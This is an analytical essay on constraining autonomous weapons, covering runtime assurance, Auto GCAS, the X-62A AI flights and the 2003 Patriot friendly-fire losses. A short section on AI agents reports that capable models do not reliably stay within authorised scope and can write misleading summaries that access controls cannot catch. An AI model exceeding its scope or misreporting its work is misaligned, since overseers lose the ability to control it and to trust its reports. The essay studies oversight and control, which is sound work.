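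The repair is barely worth making on these numbers, and the enemy can change them. Once the enemy learns that doubtful shapes can get through, it will try to make its drones look doubtful. If it succeeds with 100 of the 200, 20 will get through and kill 10 people. More operators might help. If they answered too late in only one case in 20, 5 of the disguised drones would get through and kill two or three people a year, but the base would have to staff the extra posts day and night.

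The commander could also install a second sensor that recognises a helicopter's rotor, and forbid the gun to fire without approval when either sensor detects a helicopter. Suppose each sensor misses one helicopter in ten. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will miss only one in a hundred. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, uses a formula that shows what this leaves out. He applies it to a program that writes a flaw and another that fails to notice it, but it fits two sensors as well:

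chance that both fail = (failure rate of one × failure rate of the other) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail in the same cases. Suppose it rains heavily 10% of the time, and each sensor then misses 55% of helicopters, compared with 5% in dry weather. Each still misses 10% on average. But both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%, which is more than three times the 1% we get by multiplying the two averages. The covariance is the difference, 2.25 percentage points.

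The commander's six rules had no limit on weather, and adding one would remove most of this risk. If the gun could fire without approval only in dry weather, both sensors would miss only 0.25% (0.05²) of the helicopters that arrived in those conditions. In rain, an operator would have to approve every shot, and the enemy could use weather forecasts to time an attack for then.

### Why the law of war is hard to write as rules

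The law of war protects medical aircraft, whether or not their transponders work. This protection comes from the duty of distinction, which allows a force to attack fighters and military objects but not civilians, civilian objects or others whom the law protects. Rules about what a system may attack, and where, can approximate part of this duty. Tanks and warships are military by nature, so an object that software recognises as a tank is usually a lawful target. Limiting attacks to areas that civilians have left can make up for poor recognition, because a mistake there is less likely to kill a civilian.

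Other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone uses them or where they are. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same in both uses, and people are even harder to classify, since a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender wears the same uniform as one who is fighting. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

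Better recognition would not solve the problem of proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose a commander sets a limit of two civilian deaths for destroying one tank. The tank might be leading an assault on a town or sitting in a repair yard with no engine. Two deaths could be acceptable in the first case and outrageous in the second. The commander could set a separate limit for each situation, but would then have to foresee the situations, and choosing each number would still take the judgement that the numbers were supposed to replace.

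A limit of zero expected civilian harm removes the need to weigh that harm against military advantage. If a weapon must hold fire whenever a civilian is within 200 metres, its attacks should harm almost no civilians, provided its sensors find every civilian in that range. Sensors miss some civilians, especially those indoors. The rule is sensible for many weapons, but it forbids some attacks that the law allows and rewards an enemy who parks tanks beside a school.

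### Can the commander judge in advance?

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that nobody needs to program proportionality, because the commander weighs it when setting the limits. US policy is roughly in line with this view. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of it. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, a human likewise assesses the legal obligations.

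The reply is convincing for a gun that defends a ship on the open sea, where little that affects the judgement is likely to change within a few minutes. On land, its strength depends on how long the authorisation lasts. Suppose a commander sends a drone at six in the morning to attack up to three tanks along a stretch of road, and lets it search until six in the evening. Scouts have found no civilians there, so the commander reasonably expects little harm to them. At ten, families fleeing a nearby town start using the road, and the drone then finds a tank between their cars. An attack would be within the limits on target type, area, time and number, but the commander judged it proportionate when the road was empty of civilians.

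If there is a 10% chance each hour that civilians arrive, the chance that the road is still empty is about 95% after half an hour and about 28% (0.9¹²) after twelve hours. A time limit therefore controls how outdated the commander's judgement can become, and twelve hours is far too long for this road.

The law also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. That duty has little effect if nobody is watching the road. The commander could require the drone to refer the case to a person if it detects more than five other vehicles near the tank. This would catch the line of cars but miss families on foot under the trees, because the commander had to guess in advance which changes would matter. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the drone will also get no answer and will follow its default. A commander who takes proportionality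 seriously would then choose short authorisations and a default of holding fire, and accept that some tanks will get away.

So the reply works when the commander can predict the scene for as long as the weapon is active. The December draft includes a version of this condition. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. Governments that accept this condition can still disagree about how much users must be able to predict.

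### Ceilings on autonomy

The limits so far apply to one system on one mission, but an organisation can also set a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action, whichever system carries it out. Ghanem proposes such a scheme for software security, with five levels of autonomy and five criteria for choosing between them. The criteria are the action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed it is to an adversary.

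Ghanem does not want a person to approve everything. He cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which software had to find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. A company can often test a software repair before using it and withdraw it afterwards, which is a good reason to set a high limit on what the software may do without approval. Under Ghanem's proposal, people would keep authority over the specification that machines check their work against, accountability, and the power to halt the system as a last resort.

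Here is how the invented base might use two of his criteria, reversibility and consequence, with MITRE's five levels:

| Action | Reversible? | Worst likely consequence | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | Yes | Another object goes unseen | 5: the system acts alone |
| Jam a drone's radio link | Partly | The drone falls on someone | 4: the system acts unless a person vetoes it |
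| Fire at a small drone over empty ground | No | Loss of a friendly drone | 4: the system acts unless a person vetoes it |
| Fire at anything that may carry people | No | Death of everyone aboard | 3: the system acts only with a person's agreement |

This ceiling would have saved the helicopter, because the commander could not have written rule 4 for an aircraft that might carry people. But the software has to assign each object to a row, and its classification of the helicopter was uncertain. To be safe, the base must put every doubtful object in the bottom row. Some drones then get through while the gun waits for an answer, just as when the base reversed rule 4.

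One advantage of a ceiling over comparing error rates case by case is that it holds even when the estimates are poor. A government that has ruled out automatic nuclear launch does not have to reconsider because a contractor reports a slightly lower rate of false alarms. This rigidity is a disadvantage when the evidence is good. If years of realistic trials showed that software recognised helicopters far better than operators do, a fixed ceiling would still leave that judgement to the operators.

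Sorting actions into classes can also hide how one action affects another. Turning a camera looks harmless and easy to undo, so the base lets the software do it alone. But if that camera provides the only picture an operator sees before approving a shot, pointing it at the wrong object could get someone killed.

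## Enforcing the limits while the system runs

A written limit restrains a machine only when a mechanism, or a person with a working stop button, enforces it. For example, a commander can write that a drone must stay inside a 5 km by 2 km box, but the drone may fly out if nothing compares its position with the box and turns it back at the edge.

Engineers could build the limit into the software that flies the drone and prove that the software always obeys it. This is rarely possible with a trained model, because nobody can read its rules. Testing alone is not enough either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that commercial aviation requires strict evidence of safety against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours.

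Their tutorial describes another approach, runtime assurance. Engineers leave the complex controller unproven and add a separate, simpler mechanism that monitors it and takes over before the controller breaks a limit.

### Propose, predict, switch

Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a wall, and a complex controller (a neural network, say) is driving. The runtime-assurance mechanism repeats these steps many times a second:

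1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. A monitor predicts the car's position and speed a moment later if it takes that action.
3. From that predicted point, the monitor simulates a simple backup, which is to brake as hard as possible.
4. If the simulated car stops before the wall, a switch lets the proposed action through.
5. If it doesn't, the switch hands control to the backup, and the car brakes now.

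In an example with invented numbers, the car is 30 metres from the wall, travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The controller proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. After one step of acceleration, the car would be 28.0 metres from the wall and need 25.8 to stop, so the switch allows it. After a second step, it would be 25.9 metres away and need 26.5, so the switch blocks it. The car brakes instead and stops about two metres from the wall.

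The car can always stop in time because the switch accepts an action only after checking that braking would still work afterwards. This check doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the controller, and that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. They still want some confidence in the controller itself, which runtime assurance is meant to supplement.

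### The safe-set condition

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, in an example from Hobbs and colleagues, has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of states, from which it can still stop. Engineers call this the safe set, and often describe it with a control barrier function, written h:

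S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

Here x is the state of the car (its position and speed), and h(x) is its safety margin. S is the set of all states in which that margin is zero or more. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus its stopping distance. If the car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so h is 30 − 25 = 5 metres.

The car must also stay in the safe set. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a condition for each step:

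h(xₜ₊₁) − (1 − η)h(xₜ) ≥ 0

The current state is xₜ, and xₜ₊₁ is the state one step later. The number η (eta), between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the margin the car may use up in one step. If η is 0.2, at least 80% of the margin must remain, so a margin of 5 metres may shrink to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56, but never below zero. The guarantee holds only if the car has an action that meets the condition in every safe state.

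This allows a gentler intervention than a switch. With a margin of 35 metres, the car may lose up to 7 metres in a step. Accelerating would use far less than that, so the mechanism lets the controller accelerate. With a margin of 5 metres, the car may lose only 1 metre. Accelerating would use nearly 3, so the mechanism applies the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed, which is braking at about half strength.

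The mathematics assumes that the monitor's estimate of the state is accurate, which an enemy can prevent by jamming satellite navigation. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) is about control barrier functions under this kind of uncertainty. One simple remedy is a larger safety buffer. If the drone's estimate of its position may be wrong by 300 metres in any direction, its owners can shrink the box by 300 metres on every side, from 5 km by 2 km to 4.4 km by 1.4 km. That removes 38% of the area, before they allow any room for turning.

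Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may climb first and cross the boundary while doing so. This is sensible if the boundary protects a farmer from noise, but if it is a national border, someone should consider before the flight whether crossing it is acceptable.

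### The F-16's ground-collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

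Auto GCAS is runtime assurance with a human pilot as the complex controller. Using a digital terrain map, it repeatedly computes the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. As soon as this path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the jet is sure to clear the ground, according to Edwards AFB, the US air base where testers proved the system. The pilot gets control back as soon as the danger has passed.

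The difficult question was how long the system should wait before acting. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery at the limit of their comfort. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if waiting another 1.5 seconds would make it too late to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted. At 400 knots, a jet covers about 300 metres in that time.

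The developers ranked their requirements in an order that looks upside down for a safety device:

1. Do no harm. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, for example, or when one of the subsystems it relies on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it.
2. Do not interfere. It must stay out of landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

An example with invented numbers shows why preventing collisions can come last among the system's priorities. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes if it were always on, but it interrupts so often that pilots turn it off on half their flights. It then prevents only 49%. A version that waits longer before interrupting would prevent only 90%, but if pilots always leave it on, it prevents nearly twice as many crashes as the first.

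The order also depends on whether a pilot is aboard. If a sensor fails and Auto GCAS shuts itself off, an F-16 normally still has a conscious pilot to fly it. An unmanned aircraft under a learned controller would have nobody to take over, so its designers would probably need to add a second backup or program it to land immediately.

### What pilots reported

Hobbs and colleagues summarise several studies of pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. Pilots liked the roll and pull because it matched their training. They trusted the system more because they could turn it off and could adjust its sensitivity, using a second mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Test pilots trusted it more when they knew it was 98% reliable.

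Their trust was also fragile. One pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers took the problem seriously and kept false alarms very rare.

Pilots who have seen Auto GCAS save someone are unsurprisingly enthusiastic about it. O'Sullivan, who watched it save a student, told the Edwards base's news service that "it does what it's supposed to and it works". His squadron's pilots have to check that the system is on before they fly, which is evidence that they rely on it, but not that they trust it.

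### Counting the saves

Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli branch of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. She gave the figures while announcing a contract to fit the system to Israel's F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same totals.

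Sources disagree on the exact number of saves. EurAsian Times describes three incidents, including one in which an F-22 came within 1,730 feet of the water. The US Air Force Safety Center credits the software with all three saves, but Lockheed Martin credits it with only one. It is fairly easy to say what would have happened to an unconscious pilot in a steep dive, but harder if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a second later.

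A dozen aircraft saved is a small number for a system in service since 2014, but it addresses a major hazard. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force's research laboratory. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The number of aircraft saved cannot confirm that percentage, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

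Two incidents in Taiwan involved F-16Vs without Auto GCAS, which Taiwan had ordered but not yet installed, partly because its older jets have analogue flight controls. In December 2025 a pilot passed out in a hard turn and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke him. A month later another F-16V crashed into the sea. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the second accident on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer, so it would not have worked either if that computer had failed. A backup gives little protection against faults in equipment it shares with the system it backs up.

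### Why this delegation worked

Auto GCAS deals with one hazard that engineers can measure. The ground is fixed and isn't disguised, and the system can compute how close a recovery would bring the jet to it. Engineers also know a safe action in advance, because an aircraft about to hit the ground should nearly always climb, whatever its pilot was trying to do. The system takes control only briefly, then returns it to the pilot, who loses very little if the recovery was unnecessary.

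The takeover also serves the pilot's wishes, because an unconscious pilot would want the jet to pull up even though he did not choose it at that moment. Many other delegated decisions go against the wishes of the person affected, such as a claimant whose payments stop or a man whom a drone has picked out.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A (VISTA) is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, a DARPA programme let AI controllers fly it for the first time. The controllers had learned by practising in simulation, so no engineer had written down how they should manoeuvre. They flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but did find some differences between the flights and the simulations.

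The AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations, but the simulations had no rules against breaking the aircraft by overloading its structure. That gap could have been fatal in live flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the team added structural limits before the live flights. A controller trained only to win may overload the aircraft unless its training or something outside it prevents this.

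In 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, with the jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards AFB reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the software within a day. It also cites a DARPA video's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

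Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the AI independently. They never had to do so during the dogfights, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. DVIDS also reports that the military had previously prohibited machine learning in such work, partly because this kind of independent control was lacking.

These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from the people who ran the programme, and 21 flights are too few to show that failures are rare. The flights also cannot show how well the software limits would work with nobody in the cockpit. The limits governed how the aircraft flew. The weapons were simulated, and everyone knew which aircraft was the opponent, so the AI never had to judge whether a target was lawful.

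### Where the method stops

Runtime assurance needs a limit that a monitor can measure and a fallback that is safe. Here is how four limits compare:

| Limit | What the monitor can measure | Fallback | Is the fallback safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit the ground | Distance between the recovery path and the terrain | Roll upright and climb | Nearly always |
| Don't overload the wings | Force on the aircraft | Turn less sharply | Usually, unless a missile is chasing it |
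| Don't fire within 200 metres of a hospital on the map | Distance to the hospital | Hold fire | For the hospital, but perhaps not for troops under attack |
| Don't fire at civilians | No direct measurement | Hold fire | Only if the person is not about to attack |

The question "Is this person a civilian?" meets neither condition. A camera can measure a person's height and speed, but being a civilian is a legal status that depends on what the person does and which organisation he belongs to. No sensor detects that status, and a barrier function has no distance to the boundary to work with. Engineers can add a second classifier as a monitor, but it would give them another estimate rather than the kind of measurement Auto GCAS uses, and it may be wrong in the same cases as the first, like the second sensor at the invented base.

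Holding fire is not always a safe fallback either. Suppose a man is walking towards a checkpoint with something under his coat. If he is a farmer carrying a tool, holding fire is right, but if he is carrying a bomb, the soldiers may die. The safe action depends on what he is carrying, which the monitor can't determine. Climbing, by contrast, is safe whether the pilot is asleep, confused or distracted.

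Holding fire when in doubt is an acceptable fallback for a drone hunting parked vehicles, because it adds little risk to troops. But the monitor still has to detect the doubt, and a classifier can report high confidence when it is wrong. The reliable limits are those on place, time and the number of shots, which a position sensor, a clock and a counter can enforce.

### Telling an AI agent to stay in bounds

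AI agents are language models that can operate other software, for example to search files, send messages or place orders. Their owners often write limits into the agents' instructions. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the most capable models don't reliably stay within their authorised scope, and that this was one reason the US company OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

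An instruction therefore does not enforce a limit, because it works only if the model follows it, and that is in doubt. The instructor over Arizona gave a clear instruction three times, but the pilot was unconscious and could not follow it.

To enforce a limit on an agent, its owners have to build the limit into something the agent can't change. Suppose an army uses an agent to plan deliveries and doesn't want it to alter other units' orders. The army can write that rule in the agent's instructions, or give the agent an account that can read those orders but not edit them. The restricted account blocks any attempted change, whatever led the model to attempt it, as long as the agent can't get hold of another account. Blocking the change is also fairly safe here, because the old order stands until a person looks at it.

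But permissions have the same weakness as the monitor on a weapon. They can stop the agent from editing an order but not from writing a misleading summary of one, because no sensor or access rule can detect that a summary is misleading.

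## What a human supervisor needs in order to supervise

When no sensor or access rule can detect that a system has broken a limit, organisations usually rely on a person to notice, and that person needs more than a stop button to do so.

### Six conditions

1. **Time.** The supervisor has long enough to notice a problem, form a view and act.
2. **Independent information.** Some of the evidence comes from outside the system, such as another unit's radar.
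3. **Practised skill.** The supervisor has recently handled hard cases, including some that the system got wrong.
4. **Authority to refuse.** Orders and training allow the supervisor to say no.
5. **A workable alternative.** Something else can deal with the problem if the supervisor stops the system.
6. **A manageable load.** The cases are few enough for the supervisor to pay attention to each.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, had independent reasons to doubt the false alarm of 1983, but protocol gave him no authority to act on them.

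Supervision can fail if any one of the six conditions is missing. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only 53% (0.9⁶). In practice they tend to fail together, because a heavy attack takes away both time and attention. All six would then hold in more than 53% of cases, but several would be missing in the heaviest attacks.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

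After the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, asked in an email how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had first worked on the system in the 1970s, answers in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that armies should not expect sustained vigilance. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is hard mental work, and few people can keep it up for long. Operators also feel safe when a system has been right for months, so they stop checking.

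Operators who no longer do a task themselves lose track of what is happening, so they notice faults later and need longer to take over. This is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Over the years they also lose the skill to do the task. The underlying difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the hardest situations, which they have practised least. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which a person has to step in are hard to reproduce.

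Automation can therefore increase the amount of training operators need. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley had warned about over-reliance on the system in an unpublished 1992 paper. By Hawley's own account, one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Official inquiries also criticised the crews' training.

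### The Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot guards lower airspace, which is full of aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. After the war, the Army had great confidence in it.

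During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same weeks, and the Patriots fired at friendly aircraft on two of them, or about one in 20,000. Even so, those two made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements. When real attacks are this rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

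Patriot crews had some reason to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw ballistic missiles that did not exist and American aircraft displayed as ballistic missiles.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a coded query, got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen.

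The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

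The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably also have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The Cove puts the time from the Tornado's classification to its destruction at three minutes, which may include more than the crew's time to decide. Even with more time, the crew would have had little independent evidence to consider. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

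### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, but nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot had also made a mistake, because he believed the battery was an enemy one.

It is less clear what the Patriot had classified the F-16 as, or how long the Patriot's crew had to react. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The claim comes from a single news site, but if it is true, nobody saw the screen or could have stopped a launch. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Lambeth as writing that some other pilots had to manoeuvre violently and make frantic calls to radar control planes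 before a Patriot would break its lock.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned them to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. Hawley says there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference between radars produced the track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them, but had forgotten or never knew that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

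Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch. Each one's report made the others "increasingly confident". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

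In both accounts, the operators mistakenly believed there was a missile. In Central Command's account, they also thought they had confirmation, but two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake. Neither account gives the time the operators had to decide. The second battery reported the track seconds after the first, and a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission to fire.

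An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said that nobody would face discipline.

The commanders' safeguard added a human step, but it made the decision to fire part of an order that sounded like preparation. If the system had required a separate order to fire, confirmed by a clear "yes", the director would have had the second look that commanders wanted.

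### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred their crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The Patriots fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Stopping a system is safe only if something else can do its job, and the troops had little else to protect them from ballistic missiles.

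The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the US military to repair the encrypted IFF system, which was already well known to perform poorly in exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

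The Army added oversight to the chain of command for engagements and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer and that soldiers still left the job before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Some of the same weaknesses appeared in another service in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators described the captain's "low situational awareness" and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Militarnyi reports that the faulty equipment included the identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

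### The case for control in the design

If supervisors fail this often, perhaps people should exercise control earlier. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues for this in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives. When they see one, they could attack a harmless van or let a bomb through, and reducing one risk raises the other. Santoro thinks governments and commanders should choose the balance in advance and build it into the system, because people under fire will be inconsistent.

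A simple formula shows what they would have to choose. If the aim is to minimise expected losses, attack when:

chance of a threat > loss from a wrong attack ÷ (loss from a wrong attack + loss from a missed threat)

Suppose a wrong attack would kill five civilians and a missed bomb would kill 20 soldiers. If every death counts equally, the threshold for attacking is a 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%, probability that there is a bomb. If a civilian's death counts twice as much as a soldier's, the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 20), or 33%. Lawyers may well reject both thresholds as too low. That disagreement is a good reason to set the threshold beforehand rather than leave it to a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

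Santoro's view explains the Tornado's loss well. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the self-defence rules, the training and the aircraft's route. None was a lapse by the Patriot crew in the minute they had to decide. Narrower criteria might have prevented the alarm, which is better than relying on someone to overrule it.

His argument is weaker where a supervisor knows something the system doesn't. He rejects relying on an operator who is short of time and has "no more information than the system itself possesses". The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado were in roughly this position, but largely because their communications equipment had not arrived. A link to headquarters would have given them a better chance of catching the error.

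Critics object that war is too varied for rules set in advance. Santoro asks why a stressed person would do better than a model in a situation new to both. That is a fair question if both must immediately choose whether to fire, but a person can also ask another unit or recognise that the situation makes no sense. Designers can program a system to wait or refer unusual cases, but the system may not detect that a case is unusual. The Tornado, for example, met all the criteria for a missile.

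### How much designers can foresee

Control through design works only as well as designers can predict how people will use the system. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces several military accidents to software decisions that contractors and officials made years earlier. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's tracking had become less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

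Designers can also make supervision harder. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display showed altitude but not its rate of change, which operators had to work out by comparing readings during a fight. An engineer with combat experience had asked for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. His managers had some reasonable objections, such as limited space on the display, and his supervisor said that the Navy had never requested one. A mix-up of track numbers is among the other explanations for the error, but Ding argues that better design should have dealt with that risk too.

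Ding recommends having operators try early versions and continually changing the software in response. Hawley similarly complains that in military purchasing, serious tests come so late that hardly anything can change. Both agree with Santoro that design matters, but their evidence suggests it should not be treated as finished before a system goes to war.

Santoro would also keep operators as "vigilant monitors" who watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. This is sensible for a system that makes thousands of small decisions, because errors build up into a visible pattern. But the Patriots had only 11 engagements, and the first mistaken one killed two people. Hawley also says that people monitor badly, so Santoro's operators would need the same practice, information and manageable workload as any other supervisor.

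### Control or command?

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, but it broadly means that a person must have real influence over the use of force, not just press a button. The UN group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and proposes command as a better model.

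Australian military doctrine defines command as responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Under "mission command", a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. This suits a commander who cannot approve every movement because there are many robots or the radio link is unreliable. It also fits how armed forces already work, since generals do not approve every shot a platoon fires.

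Mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A human subordinate who understands the purpose of an order can fill its gaps. A human launcher crew who heard "Bring your launchers to ready" could have asked whether the director also wanted them to fire. The Patriot's software had no representation of the director's purpose, so it treated the change of status as permission to fire.

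## Approving targets at high volume: Gaza and Iran

In an air campaign, software can give the officers who choose targets hundreds to approve in a day. By contrast, Patriot crews in 2003 waited through weeks of war for 11 engagements.

### From sensor to approval

A targeting support system gathers what an armed force knows about possible targets and helps its staff choose among them. It works roughly like this:

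1. Satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants supply raw information.
2. Analysts or software turn the information into records. The record for a building gives its location, its use and the date when someone last checked it.
3. Software combines the records and may score them, for example by how likely a person is to be a fighter.
4. The software ranks the targets and may suggest a weapon for each.
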